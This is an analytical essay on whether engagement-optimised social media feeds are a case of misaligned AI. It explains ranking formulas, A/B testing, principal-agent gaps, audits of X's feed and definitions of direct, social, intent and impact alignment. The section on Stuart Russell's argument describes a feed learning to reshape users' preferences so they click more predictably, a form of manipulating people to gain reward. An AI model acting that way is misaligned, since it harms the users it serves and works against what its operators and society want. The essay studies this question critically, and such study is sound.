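# Engagement Metrics and Operator Intent: Are Social Media Feeds a Case of AI Misalignment?

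## How a feed is ranked and who sets its goal

Social media companies use recommender systems, software that picks and orders the items each user sees. Critics often cite these feeds as a real case of misaligned AI, arguing that companies set them to maximise engagement and that they harmed users and public life. Did the software fail to pursue what people wanted from it, or did it do roughly what the companies intended, so that the harm comes from corporate incentives and the choice of metric?

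An engagement metric is a count of user behaviour, such as clicks, comments, watch time or return visits, that a company uses as a target. The company is the feed's operator, meaning that it creates, runs and controls the system. Operators keep many details of their feeds private, but the basic design is public and differs little between platforms. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) reconstructs this design from company blog posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents.

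### From millions of posts to one feed

A large platform may have millions of items it could show a given user. Automated filters first remove items that break the platform's rules or flag them for a lower position. A fast, fairly crude algorithm then cuts the pool to about 500 candidates. On platforms where users follow one another, the candidates are mostly recent posts from accounts the user follows. Elsewhere, a smaller version of the main ranking model often selects the candidates.

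Machine learning models then estimate how likely the user is to react to each candidate post in each of several ways. Arvind Narayanan (2023) explains in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* that the basic method is to look at how similar users reacted to similar posts. Meta says that Facebook's feed uses thousands of signals and more than 100 prediction models. X's (2026) documentation for its "For You" feed lists fifteen reactions, including likes, replies, time spent on the post, blocks and reports.

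Engineers train these models on past behaviour and judge them by their accuracy. A model that puts the chance of a comment at 3% is a good model if about three in a hundred such users do comment, and it makes no difference whether the comments are friendly or furious. Judgements of value come in at the next step. The platform multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by their totals:

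score = (weight for likes × P(like)) + (weight for comments × P(comment)) + …

P(like) is the predicted probability that the user will like the post. Suppose the feed has two candidate posts. Post A, a holiday photograph, has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment. Post B, an argument about parking, has a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a comment.

| | P(like) | P(comment) | Score with both weights at 1 | Score with comments weighted 30 |
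|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.94 |

With equal weights the photograph comes first. With comments weighted 30 the argument wins by more than two to one, and in fact it overtakes as soon as the comment weight passes 3. The model's predictions are the same in both columns. People chose the weights. (A ratio of 30 is not far-fetched: Facebook once gave a reshare thirty times the weight of a like, according to Narayanan. The percentages are generous, since on most platforms users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts they see.)

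A large weight does not by itself prove that a company values the behaviour it applies to. The weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts of past actions, so a weight of 30 does not make one actual comment worth thirty actual likes. Rare reactions also need larger weights to affect the order at all. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a reading of the code that X released in August 2026, reports that the code explicitly gives this as a reason for the size of some weights.

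People do not always set each weight by hand. Thorburn and colleagues mention Google and LinkedIn as companies that have used an algorithm to find the weights that best serve one overriding metric, such as retention, the rate at which users keep coming back. People still chose that metric. X says it has removed every hand-engineered feature from its system so that the model learns relevance from users' histories alone. But the weights are still outside the model, and JOPR found that they are constants in a configuration file. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* points out that platforms also revise their weights often.

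Engagement is the largest part of the ranking formula on most platforms, but it is never the only part. Blocks and reports carry negative weights. Other terms lower the rank of posts that a classifier marks as clickbait or probable misinformation, and Facebook adds predictions of whether a user would call a post "worth your time" in a survey. After the posts are sorted, another step usually spreads out those by the same author or on the same subject. "They told it to maximise engagement" therefore describes the main term fairly but leaves out the rest of the instruction.

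According to Narayanan, companies use engagement as a substitute for goals they cannot measure for each post. A company may care about advertising revenue, keeping users content and perhaps civic goals, but none of these helps software decide which post to show one person at one moment, because nobody can trace the effect of that single choice on revenue next year. Clicks and comments supply feedback on every post within seconds.

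### How tests and targets decide what ships

Engineers keep proposing changes to the formula, and to the buttons, notifications and layout around it, so the company needs a way to decide which changes to keep. Its main tool is the A/B test, in which it gives the new version to a random group of users, leaves another group with the old one, and compares what the two groups do.

*Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) explains that technology companies such as Google, Uber and Airbnb choose a "north star" metric to set priorities and judge progress. When a test gives promising results, the team usually takes the change to a launch review to decide whether every user gets it. The north star is typically broad and slow to move, and *Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where to Find Them* (2024) notes that many experiments fail to change it by a statistically significant amount. Teams therefore rely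 on proxy metrics, which move faster and which they expect to track the north star.

A company can have several targets at once. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a day-long workshop with staff from seven large platforms and sorts these targets into four levels.

| Level | What the company uses it for | Typical measures |
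|---|---|---|
| Topline objective | Goals for a team or the whole company | Daily active users, revenue, share of views going to rule-breaking posts |
| Holdback objective | Team goals over 6 to 12 months, comparing users who got the new features with a group who did not | Change in views, daily active users, quality |
| Launch objective | Deciding whether one feature ships, usually after 1 to 2 weeks | Change in clicks, views, quality |
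| Value function objective | The terms in the ranking formula | Predicted chance of a click, predicted quality |

The statement that a platform "maximises engagement" could be true at one of these levels and false at another. Tom Cunningham, the workshop paper's lead author, writes in a separate essay, *Ranking by Engagement*, that individual teams often have targets for short-run engagement, while the leadership cares most about long-run retention. He says the leadership would generally give up a good deal of engagement for a small gain in retention.

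The decision to launch a version can be almost mechanical. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025), a study of testing at Netflix, compares several explicit rules, including one that launches the version with the highest statistically significant gain in the proxy metric. Netflix is a streaming service and its tests cover more than ranking, but the same logic applies to social media feeds. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* reports that a single platform may run thousands of short tests a year, and that most platforms do not keep comparison groups for longer than a business quarter.

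Applying such a rule a few thousand times works rather like selective breeding. Engineers propose changes for many reasons, some of them admirable, and the company keeps the ones that raise the metric. Nobody has to intend the accumulated result, or even notice it. If angry posts draw comments and comments are the launch metric, changes that happen to favour angry posts will tend to survive review, whatever their designers intended. The whole organisation optimises for the metric along with the model, and people's decisions about what to launch may shape the feed as much as machine learning does.

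The Knight-Georgetown Institute found that companies also often tie staff performance targets to engagement, and bonuses and promotions depend on those targets. In *Feed Ranking and Social Harms*, Naomi Shiffman of the Integrity Institute, a group of technology workers with platform safety experience, says that an employee who wins approval for a change that lowers engagement must then stop the rest of the company from accidentally undoing it. A TechYes news item quotes Karen Hao's 2021 MIT Technology Review article on Facebook: "If a model reduces engagement too much, it's discarded."

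Companies know that proxy metrics are imperfect. In *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, Chou (2026) proposes a formula, used for some experiments at Netflix, for deciding how much weight to give a proxy and the north star. The north star gets more weight when an experiment is large enough to measure it well, and the proxy gets more when past experiments show that it is a good guide. The formula corrects only for the gap between these two company metrics, so it leaves out any harm that neither one measures.

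A/B tests miss some harms. A user who decides over six months that an app adds nothing to their life will leave long after most tests have ended, and by then the company will have made many other changes that could explain the departure. Harm to society is even harder to detect. The tests assume that what happens to one user does not affect another, and Narayanan points out that collective harms break this assumption. If a ranking change makes an election campaign nastier, users who never received the change experience the same campaign, so the two groups may look identical. He considers such harms impossible to measure this way even in theory. That is a little strong, since a company could compare whole regions instead of individual users, but it would have few regions to compare and the results would be very noisy.

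### The chain of delegation

Economists call the party who delegates a task the principal and the party who carries it out the agent. A feed is at the end of a chain of such delegations, which runs from users and society to the firm, then to a metric, and then to a trained system.

The first link in the chain, between the public and the firm, is the least defined. Users face more posts than they can read and let the platform choose among them. Society, in a vaguer sense, lets a few firms run a large part of public conversation within the law. Neither users nor society have written down what they want in return, and the firm has other parties to please. According to another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, companies tune feeds for session length, engagement and return visits because these figures represent attention they can sell to advertisers. People disagree about whether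 the firm is the public's agent at all or simply a business that the public deals with.

The chain is more definite within the firm. The firm's managers and engineers turn its aims into a metric, and the engineers then build a system to raise that metric. The system is the last agent in the chain, and the firm is its immediate principal. Part of what the firm intended can be lost at each step.

The public-firm gap is the difference between what users and society have reason to want and what the firm wants. Suppose the owners of a video app discover that playing the next clip automatically adds twenty minutes to the average user's evening viewing. They sell advertising against that time, so they set the system to increase it, and viewing time rises. Users sleep less and, if asked on a calm morning, would rather have the twenty minutes back. The system has done what the company intended, so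 in AI alignment terms it has direct alignment with its operator, but it lacks social alignment with everyone it affects.

The firm-metric gap is the difference between what a firm wants and the metric it sets its system to raise. Suppose a photo-sharing company hopes that people will still be using its app in five years, and sets its system to raise the number of comments. Posts that offer a prize for tagging three friends fill the feed. Comments rise by a fifth, but within a year people gradually start to leave, so the company is worse off even though the system did what it was set to do.

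The metric-system gap is the difference between that number and what the trained system does. Suppose a news app trains its ranking model to raise reading time. In the training data, long reads nearly always come with a large photograph, so the model learns to favour large photographs. Publishers then begin to put them on everything. The model keeps promoting articles with large photographs while reading time falls, so the system now misses even the target its engineers gave it.

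These cases need different fixes. Better training would help the news app but not the tired viewers of the video app, because a more capable system would presumably keep them up later. The photo company needs a better metric and has strong commercial reasons to look for one, while the video company has no such reason until a law, a competitor or its users create one.

In practice, people within a firm can have different goals. If executives want retention but a team pursues comments to meet its quarterly target, the firm-metric gap lies between two parts of the company, and it becomes hard to say what "the operator" asked for.

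People disagree about which of these gaps caused the harm from social media feeds. On the operator reading, it was mainly the gap between the public and the firm, because feeds did roughly what firms asked and firms asked for something that was bad for other people. On the misalignment reading, feeds are a real case of AI failing to pursue what people want, and the gaps further down matter more, where a powerful optimiser pursues a poor proxy for its principals' goals. Both readings include the gap between the firm and its metric, which the first treats as a bad management decision and the second as a small-scale example of the alignment problem.

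## The case that feeds are misaligned AI

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has called algorithmic feeds "the first at-scale misaligned AIs". Some people who make this claim mean that the software learned to raise its metric by changing its users, which nobody had asked it to do. Others mean only that feeds serve their users or society badly, whatever the owners want. The two claims often appear together, but they need different evidence.

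### A system that changes its users

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, lead author of a widely used AI textbook, makes the stronger claim in *Human Compatible* (2019) that feeds learn to change what users want. A company tells its feed to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on the items it shows. Russell argues that the way to maximise it is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", not just to show users what they already like. The system can then keep showing them things they will click on, and the company earns more. He says people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the system learns to push users that way. The user's mind is part of the environment that the system can alter to get more reward. Russell lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences, and asks what a really intelligent algorithm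 would be able to do.

The argument works only if the system optimises for later clicks as well as the next one. Suppose a user clicks on 10% of ordinary political posts and 6% of extreme ones, but after seeing twenty extreme posts acquires a taste for them and clicks on 15%. Over a hundred posts, ordinary ones would get 10 clicks. Extreme ones would get 1.2 clicks from the first twenty and 12 from the other eighty, or 13.2 in all. A system that ranks each post by its chance of an immediate click would keep showing ordinary posts, because at the start the user is more likely to click on them. A system that maximises total clicks could show the extreme posts even though they get fewer clicks at first.

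In reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error from rewards, engineers usually express this as a sum:

total = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward from the next post, r₂ is the reward from the one after, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. If γ is 0, only r₁ counts. In the example, changing the user gives a higher total reward only if γ is above about 0.96.

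The standard ranking formula adds up predicted reactions to one post at a time, so it takes little account of later effects. Some systems optimise over longer periods, and Facebook has experimented with reinforcement learning for its notifications. A company's A/B tests could also favour changes that make users easier to please over a week or two. In that case, the testing process would be doing the optimising, and the ranking model need not have learned anything about changing people.

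The argument also requires that more predictable users click more. A user who never clicks is perfectly predictable but useless to an advertiser. The system gains only from users it can reliably get to click on something, and it is an empirical question whether political extremists fit that description better than, say, devoted football fans.

Finally, the feed must be able to change what people want, and the system must be able to detect the benefit of doing so. In 2021 a reader of the book accepted that a sophisticated enough system would behave as Russell describes, but asked for evidence that existing ones do. The reader argued that changing people is hard, and that any gain in predictability might be too small to distinguish from noise, or tiny compared with the gain from showing people what they already like. The reader also distinguished changing people's tastes from giving them information.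 If YouTube introduces someone to a new channel, they may click on its next ten videos, which would reward the system for recommending channels with many sequels. But the viewer has learned that the channel exists, and their tastes may not have changed. The reader wanted evidence, preferably empirical, that feeds change what people want when the information available to them stays the same.

A seven-week field experiment in 2023, published in *Nature*, tested the effects of X's algorithmic feed on nearly 5,000 users. Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) reports that turning on the feed appeared to move users' political opinions in a conservative direction, and that the effect lasted after they went back to a chronological feed. So a feed can probably change people's politics. But the algorithm also showed users posts from accounts they did not follow, so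 the information they received changed too. The change in opinion also doesn't show that users became more predictable, or that the system had learned to select posts for that effect. Simulated recommender systems have learned to change their users, so Russell's mechanism is possible, but the simulations don't show that any platform's feed works that way.

Russell's supporters have often pointed to YouTube. Quanta Magazine described it in 2020 as the most alarming example of misaligned AI, citing a researcher who watched Donald Trump's rallies and then got recommendations for white supremacist videos. She also found that videos about vegetarianism led to veganism and videos about jogging led to ultramarathons. The article attributes a milder idea to Russell than the one in his book: YouTube's algorithm amplified people's worst impulses and so made them easier to satisfy. The anecdotes don't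 establish even that, because a system that only copies the habits of similar viewers would also recommend ultramarathon videos if many people who watch jogging videos go on to watch them.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then an AI researcher at Berkeley, told the magazine that designers have to foresee the consequences of the incentives they give their systems, and that "a lot of engineers have made mistakes". His account puts the fault in the firm-metric gap, since the engineers chose a number that did not capture everything they wanted. Russell's story is slightly different because the company makes more money, but the system earns it by a method nobody chose. Whether this is a failure for the company depends on whether it would have objected to the method.

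### Feeds that fail users or society

The broader claim that feeds are misaligned does not depend on any hidden strategy. In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* (2019), Vendrov and Nixon argued that companies optimise the most popular feeds for metrics that are easy to measure but only weakly related to what users care about. They wrote for effective altruists, who try to work out where money and effort do the most good. They judged a feed by what users would want "if they had more information and more time to deliberate", so a feed can fail their test even if people gladly open it every day. They suggested, for example, giving users a monthly summary of how they had divided their time between topics such as politics and sport, and a way to tell the feed what division they would prefer.

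Vendrov and Nixon also estimated the size of the problem. People spent about 2.4 billion hours a day on Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, or 100 million years of human time each year. If aligned systems would make that time 1% better, the annual loss is a million quality-adjusted life years, each equal to one year of life in full health. The hours have some basis in usage figures, but the 1% is a guess, which they call conservative.

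If users would gain so much, why had companies not already made the change? Vendrov and Nixon thought that the research was too difficult and risky for companies to fund, and partly a public good, so that no single company had enough reason to pay for it. They expected firms to adopt aligned feeds eagerly once someone had shown that they were practical and profitable. This early version of the misalignment reading therefore does not cast the firm as its users' opponent. (They gave a probability of about 30% that their model was wrong in a way that would badly undermine the analysis.)

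The essay originally stated as fact that feeds were extremely addictive and had side effects including damaged relationships, reduced cognitive capacity and political radicalisation. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, checked the linked sources and found little support for these claims. Two were news articles, one was a study of what people believe about Facebook's algorithm, and the last was a paper on phones and cognitive capacity. Shah asked why recommender systems should be blamed for the effect in that paper when email could as easily be the cause. He remained unsure whether there was a major problem. In October 2021 Vendrov and Nixon added a note conceding that the evidence of concrete harm from recommender systems was "quite weak and speculative", but said their main argument did not depend on it.

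Their argument does not depend on evidence of harm, since a feed can be much worse than it could be without doing any damage. Such evidence is needed for the common claim that misaligned AI has already harmed people on a large scale. In *How strong is the evidence of unaligned AI systems causing harm?*, Eevee (2020) asked effective altruists for a proper meta-analysis. One study had found no evidence that YouTube's recommendations radicalise people, but critics replied that it had not looked at logged-in users, who get personalised suggestions. On the other side, Eevee worried that a well-known list of technology's harms included only studies that had found harm.

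In reply to Vendrov and Nixon, an engineer who worked on Netflix's recommender raised another difficulty, which is how to measure alignment. The engineer said people would surely prefer Netflix's suggestions to random ones, and asked which preference was the real one if more people cancelled when Netflix followed their stated preferences. Another commenter answered that YouTube's recommendations kept them watching for longer than they wanted, and suggested a minimal test of whether users are better off with the recommender than without it.

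Both sides of that exchange considered only users. In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) start from a common definition of alignment, that an AI system should act in accordance with the values of the principal it acts for. They then aim to align recommendations with "the goals of users, system designers, and society as a whole". A profitable feed that makes its users miserable may count as aligned if the company is the only principal, but it cannot if users and society are principals too.

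A drawback of this definition is that every feed will be somewhat misaligned with somebody, because the parties want different things. Stray and colleagues deliberately leave open how to rank the competing values. They propose ways for the people affected to take part in the decision, because designers currently notice first the problems that affect them and their friends. They also warn that fixing one problem can create another. The paper calls clickbait one of the earliest recognised cases of recommender misalignment. Companies that switched from optimising for clicks to optimising for time in the app may have reduced clickbait but increased addiction.

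Brookings' *@elonmusk and @twitter* (2022), a brief by Justin Bullock and Anton Korinek, focuses mostly on the effects on society. Good selection of news and argument benefits everyone, including people who pay nothing for it, so a media company earns only a fraction of the value it creates. Professional norms at newspapers partly made up for this, but a system that maximises engagement has no such norms. Moderators remove posts that break the rules, but the system can still promote posts that barely comply, which often provoke the strongest reactions. Bullock and Korinek compare the system to a debate moderator who picks up only the most outrageous comments. They call the damage an externality, a cost that falls on people outside a transaction and so is not included in its price.

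The brief's subtitle attributes the problem with social media to "misaligned recommendation systems", but its text says Twitter's system "seems to be in direct alignment" because it is very effective at keeping users engaged. These statements are consistent because the subtitle refers to social alignment. The brief, a prominent statement of the misalignment reading, therefore accepts the main factual claim of the operator reading, perhaps too quickly. Keeping users engaged shows that the system raised its metric, but Twitter's owners could have wanted other things as well.

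Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, accepts it too. Lerman defines functional misalignment as a structural mismatch between what an algorithmic system optimises and what people want, need or value, and writes that the "systems perform as designed". The mismatch starts with the behaviour a platform can observe, in which quick emotional reactions are more frequent than considered judgements and vary less from person to person. A model that learns from this behaviour therefore predicts those reactions best, and the feed comes to favour whatever triggers them. Predictability is as important here as in Russell's argument, but Lerman's argument doesn't require anyone's preferences to change.

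Users' reactions to the feed then become training data for the next round, so small early differences can grow into large ones. Lerman illustrates this with the MusicLab experiment, which asked people to evaluate songs by unknown artists and ranked the songs by earlier downloads. A few songs became far more popular than the rest, their popularity varied widely between groups with identical set-ups, and a song's quality was a poor predictor of its success. MusicLab simply counted downloads and did not personalise the ranking, so this kind of feedback loop does not require anything most people would call AI.

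Lerman argues that across millions of users, these loops produce polarisation and hostility between groups and repeatedly expose teenagers to idealised bodies and lives. This part is a hypothesis. The paper offers a framework and a research agenda, not new data, and Lerman acknowledges that researchers still dispute how far social media causes poor mental health.

### Comparing X's feed with its users' values

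Two audits of X have tried to measure how far a feed departs from what its users care about. Both use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, which includes caring, tradition, power and pleasure. They use a questionnaire to establish how much each value matters to a person, then score posts for the values they express.

In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025) collected posts from American users' own "For You" feeds and re-ranked them based on values. The language model GPT-4o scored each post from 0 to 6 on every value, and each user had a weight between −1 and 1 for each value. The ranking formula was a weighted sum like those platforms use, with value scores in place of predicted reactions.

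In the first experiment, 141 people saw pairs of unlabelled feeds, one in X's order and one sorted by a single value that they had rated highly. When asked which feed reflected that value more, they were right 76.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the second, 250 people set the weights with sliders and then tried to pick out the feed they had designed. They succeeded 72.6% of the time if they had moved one slider and 61.5% if they had moved more than one.

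The comparison with X's own ranking comes from 47 people in the second experiment who could move all 19 sliders. It uses Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. The average tau was 0.06. X's feeds also scored much higher on values centred on the self (4.14 on average) than on social ones (1.55). Pleasure scored highest at 8.86, followed by novelty at 7.13, on a scale that runs to about 42.

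Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current algorithms do not reflect the values that users want to see. A correlation near zero is weaker evidence for this than it may seem. Sorting the posts by length would probably give a similar figure, because almost any rule that X does not use would produce an unrelated order. The result shows that X does not rank by these values. It does not show that X ranks against them, or that people would be happier with the other feed, since participants were asked to recognise that feed, not whether they would rather read it.

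The finding about pleasure and novelty also needs some care. The study had no chronological feed for comparison, so the posts may simply reflect what people write on X. Pleasure and novelty are also two of the three values on which GPT-4o was less accurate than individual human raters, although by at most 0.21 points. When participants set their own sliders, they added most to the values concerned with other people's welfare (4.47 points on average), but they added nearly as much (3.83) to the group that contains pleasure, novelty and independence.

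*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compares people's values with the posts in their X feeds. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), the team recruited 715 active American users in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. A browser extension collected two feeds from each user: "Following", which shows posts from accounts the user chose, and "For You", which the algorithm selects. The accounts that people followed generally matched their values, but the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with those values than posts that agreed with them.

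Epstein and colleagues trace the clash to replies. People mostly like and repost things they agree with, but often reply to things they object to. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, yet the algorithm appeared to learn more from them than from likes, which were far more common. Michael Bernstein, the paper's senior author, says in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) that platforms misread every kind of engagement as a desire for more of the same.

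In an article that Stuff republished from The Conversation, three of the researchers report that the mismatch was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans. It is hard to tell from that ratio how bad either feed was without knowing the size of the Republican figure. They also report that the algorithm was most likely to promote posts about tradition, obeying rules and keeping society safe, and most likely to demote posts about caring, dependability, nature and people far away.

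This result is rather different from the 2025 audit's findings on pleasure and novelty. Both can be right, because the 2025 audit measured how much of each value was in the feed, while the later study measured how the algorithm changed the mix. They also sampled X about nine months apart. Both found that X's ranking does little to promote concern for other people.

The 2026 study was observational, so it cannot prove that replies caused the mismatch. Epstein told 404 Media that Democrats might see more posts they dislike because they argue with them more, or because X has more right-wing content to begin with. It is also unclear how bad a mismatch is. Someone who values caring may want to read about cruelty, and a feed that never contradicted its users would have problems too. Epstein calls "value echo chambers" very scary, and Bernstein wants feeds to strike a balance. *Engagement, user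 satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence of whether users like what they get. It found that users did not prefer the political posts that Twitter's algorithm selected for them, and that the algorithm amplified hostile posts that users said made them feel worse about their political opponents.

None of these audits measured what X wanted. The LessWrong post *Social media feeds misaligned when viewed through AI safety*, by a writer who also covered the 2025 study in a news article, asks whether such a feed is misaligned or simply aligned with the company's own motives, such as profit. The audits cannot settle this. X's managers may have wanted angry arguments because these keep people on the site, or they may have wanted contented users and given replies too much weight by mistake. The feed would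 be the same in both cases, and so would its distance from users' values.

Telling these cases apart requires evidence from inside the company, and the 2026 study prompted a little of it. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded that the company had known angry replies were causing people to see more ragebait (posts that provoke anger). He said that the month before, X had multiplied the weight on predicted replies by 15 for posts by friends, and that ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude.

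## The case that feeds did what their operators asked

People who hold the operator reading can accept that feeds do harm. They argue that companies chose engagement as a target, got it, and kept that target after seeing the results. On this view, calling the software misaligned blames it for a decision the companies made. The argument has four premises, any of which could be false.

| Premise | What would count against it |
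|---|---|
| The firm chose the objective | The target emerged without a decision by anyone responsible, or the leadership wanted a different one |
| The system raised it | Users with the ranked feed engaged no more than similar users without it |
| The firm learned of the harm | Nobody with the power to change the feed saw evidence of harm at the time |
| The firm kept the objective | After learning of the harm, the firm changed its target at a real cost to itself, or tried to change the feed's behaviour and could not |

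Narayanan points out in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that a platform has almost complete control over what it recommends, whereas a search engine has to stick fairly closely to what the user typed. Even with that control, a long series of small launches can produce a feed that nobody planned. The premise is therefore safer as a claim about a company's formal targets than about everything its feed came to favour.

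A company has to compare the feed with an alternative to show that the system raised its target. Rising engagement on a growing platform proves little, because new users or better phones could explain it. The comparison also has to run long enough to show whether early gains last.

The premise about knowledge depends on feeds having caused harm, which researchers still dispute for several of the effects that critics blame on them. A survey showing that unhappy teenagers use an app more gives executives a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the feed is the cause. The premise also depends on treating the firm as if everyone in it knew the same things. A researcher's presentation that never reached an executive is weak evidence of what the firm knew.

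The last premise depends on the order of events, because a company that keeps a target for years before anyone suspects a problem may simply not know about the problem. Small adjustments are also hard to classify. A company that lowers the weight on one reaction but still judges its teams by time spent in the app has probably kept its objective. If a company tries to change what the feed promotes and the feed does not change, the operator reading fails for that case, because the system is no longer doing what its operator asks. The companies' internal documents are the best evidence on these questions.

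All four premises are compatible with both a strong and a weak form of the operator reading. On the strong form, the company got what it wanted and would have left the feed alone even if a fix had been free. On the weak form, the company disliked some of the side effects but tolerated them because removing them would have cost more than it was willing to pay, much as a factory owner who dumps waste into a river usually doesn't want to kill the fish.

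Which form is more plausible depends on the harm. The strong form fits well when people watch for longer than they would like, because the company sells that extra viewing to advertisers. Political hostility is more like a side effect. It may come with engagement, but a company could do without it if engagement stayed the same.

*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025), a mathematical study of users whose own preferences conflict, notes that maximising engagement can have unintended results even when the algorithm's objective does not conflict with users' interests. One cause is that people give feedback on some kinds of content more often than on others. Suppose a hundred people enjoy a recipe and a football result equally, but two comment on the recipe and nine on the football. A system that counts comments will show them more football than recipes, although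 neither the company nor its users wanted that.

### Direct and social alignment

Korinek and Balwit (2022) provide the clearest terms for the operator reading in *Aligned with Whom?* They define direct alignment as an AI system pursuing goals consistent with its operator's, whether or not it imposes externalities on other people, and social alignment as it pursuing goals consistent with society's broader goals, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

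They divide direct alignment into three tasks. The operator has to work out what it wants, convey that goal to the system, and get the system to turn the goal into the right actions. Mistakes in the first two tasks produce the firm-metric gap described in the opening section, and mistakes in the last produce the metric-system gap. Social alignment adds the public-firm gap, because the goal has to take account of people other than the operator.

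Korinek and Balwit give an example of a failure of direct alignment. Ted develops software to screen job applicants' CVs. He wants it to be free of racial bias, so he leaves race out of the training data. But the system uses names, addresses and colleges, which are correlated with race, and still reproduces the bias in the data.

In their contrasting example, Mark develops a recommendation model for a social media feed to maximise engagement. When he finds out that it has sharply increased political polarisation, he does not change course. The system achieved the goal Mark gave it but caused large harms to society, so this is a failure of social alignment.

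Korinek and Balwit also give a second version of Mark's story, in which he builds the same model for the same purpose but is "dismayed" to find that it increases polarisation. They classify this case as a failure of direct alignment, because Mark specified his goal too narrowly and got side effects he had not expected. The code, the metric and the damage could be identical in both versions, with only Mark's response differing, so the operator reading depends heavily on what companies knew and what they did next.

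Neither version of the story covers the weak form of the operator reading, in which Mark is dismayed but does not change course. The most natural diagnosis here changes over time. The feed was failing Mark while he was unaware of the damage, but it was carrying out his priorities once he knew and decided that engagement was worth it. But if he kept the feed because his engineers could find no way to reduce polarisation without ruining the product, part of the failure is still technical.

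Korinek had already applied the distinction to Facebook in a 2021 Brookings article, *Why we need a new agency to regulate advanced artificial intelligence*. The article discusses the Facebook Files, the Wall Street Journal's series based on whistleblower Frances Haugen's revelations. He attributes most of the problems to a lack of social control, since Mark Zuckerberg seems to have put engagement, and with it profit and market share, ahead of the common good. But he counts the misinformation that spread on Facebook during Zuckerberg's own campaign for Covid-19 vaccines as a failure of direct control. The operator reading could therefore explain most, but not all, of the harm from one company's feed.

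Social alignment is harder to define than direct alignment because a society has no single list of goals. Korinek and Balwit start from an ideal in which society has a complete set of preferences and runs the AI system itself, which would make social alignment the same problem as direct alignment. In reality, majority votes can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, under fairly modest conditions, only a dictatorship is guaranteed to avoid such problems.

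Korinek and Balwit therefore settle for a partial ranking of the choices on which people generally agree. A system violates social alignment if it goes against one of those choices. A feed that sent extreme diet videos to teenagers with anorexia would plainly fail. Polarisation, their own example, is less clear. Most people might say they want less of it, but they would disagree about how much angry argument is healthy in a democracy and whose anger is the problem. The standard does not cover choices on which people disagree, and it permits some harms. A company whose AI takes customers from a rival harms that rival, but society accepts such harm as part of competition.

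### Doing what the designers intended

Some AI safety researchers define alignment only by what the designers or the operator intend. In the Future of Life Institute's *Rohin Shah on the State of AGI Safety Research in 2021* (2021), Shah describes an alignment failure as an AI system competently doing something its designers did not intend. If an assistant built to schedule meetings also starts sending emails its owner did not want, that is an alignment failure. If a terrorist builds an AI system that sets off a bomb in a city, Shah does not call the system misaligned, because it did what its designer intended.

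The whole purpose of the bomb was to explode, so a feed is like the bomb only if the company aimed at the damage as the terrorist did. On the weak form of the operator reading, the company foresaw polarisation and accepted it but did not aim at it. People can reasonably disagree about whether someone intends a side effect that they regret but accept, so it is unclear how Shah's definition applies to this case.

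The fact that engineers wrote the harmful target into the ranking formula themselves doesn't show that the feed did what the company wanted. Shah uses the term outer alignment for the problem of specifying a reward that matches what the designers want. For example, someone who wants an AI system to tell the truth might train it to repeat what credible-looking websites say, and the system would then repeat those websites' mistakes. Similarly, a company could want loyal users but reward its feed for producing comments. Shah's definition would count that as an alignment failure even though the feed followed its formula.

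In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano offered a definition that also refers only to the operator. He calls a system aligned with an operator, H, if it is "trying to do what H wants it to do". Korinek and Balwit, who quote this definition, observe that H may want something that does great harm to other people. The definition is also awkward to apply to a feed, because it is hard to say that a ranking model tries either to satisfy the company or to frustrate it when the model predicts reactions and contains no representation of what the company wants.

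Shah avoids this difficulty by separating intent alignment, which concerns what a system is trying to do, from impact alignment, which concerns what it does. If an AI system presses a button that launches nuclear missiles because it believes the button brings happiness, it fails only on impact. Shah organises his research around intent but says people ultimately care about impact. Impact is the more useful test for feeds because it doesn't require deciding whether a ranking model can try to do anything.

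"What the operator asked" can mean several things. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes between aligning AI with someone's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests or values. A company's instruction might be to raise comments, its intention to keep people coming back, and its interest to be in business ten years from now. A feed could follow the instruction and damage the interest. The claim that feeds did what their operators asked is easiest to prove for instructions, because they are in the code and the team targets, but proving it doesn't show that the firm got what it wanted.

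### Corporations as "slow AIs"

If a feed did what its company wanted, we still need to explain why the company wanted something harmful. In *The Alignment Problem Is Not New* (2023), the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly looks for the explanation in corporate governance. He draws on the novelist Charlie Stross's remark that corporations are "slow AIs". On this view, society has given corporations an overriding command to increase profits and shareholder value, and they pursue it at the expense of everything else.

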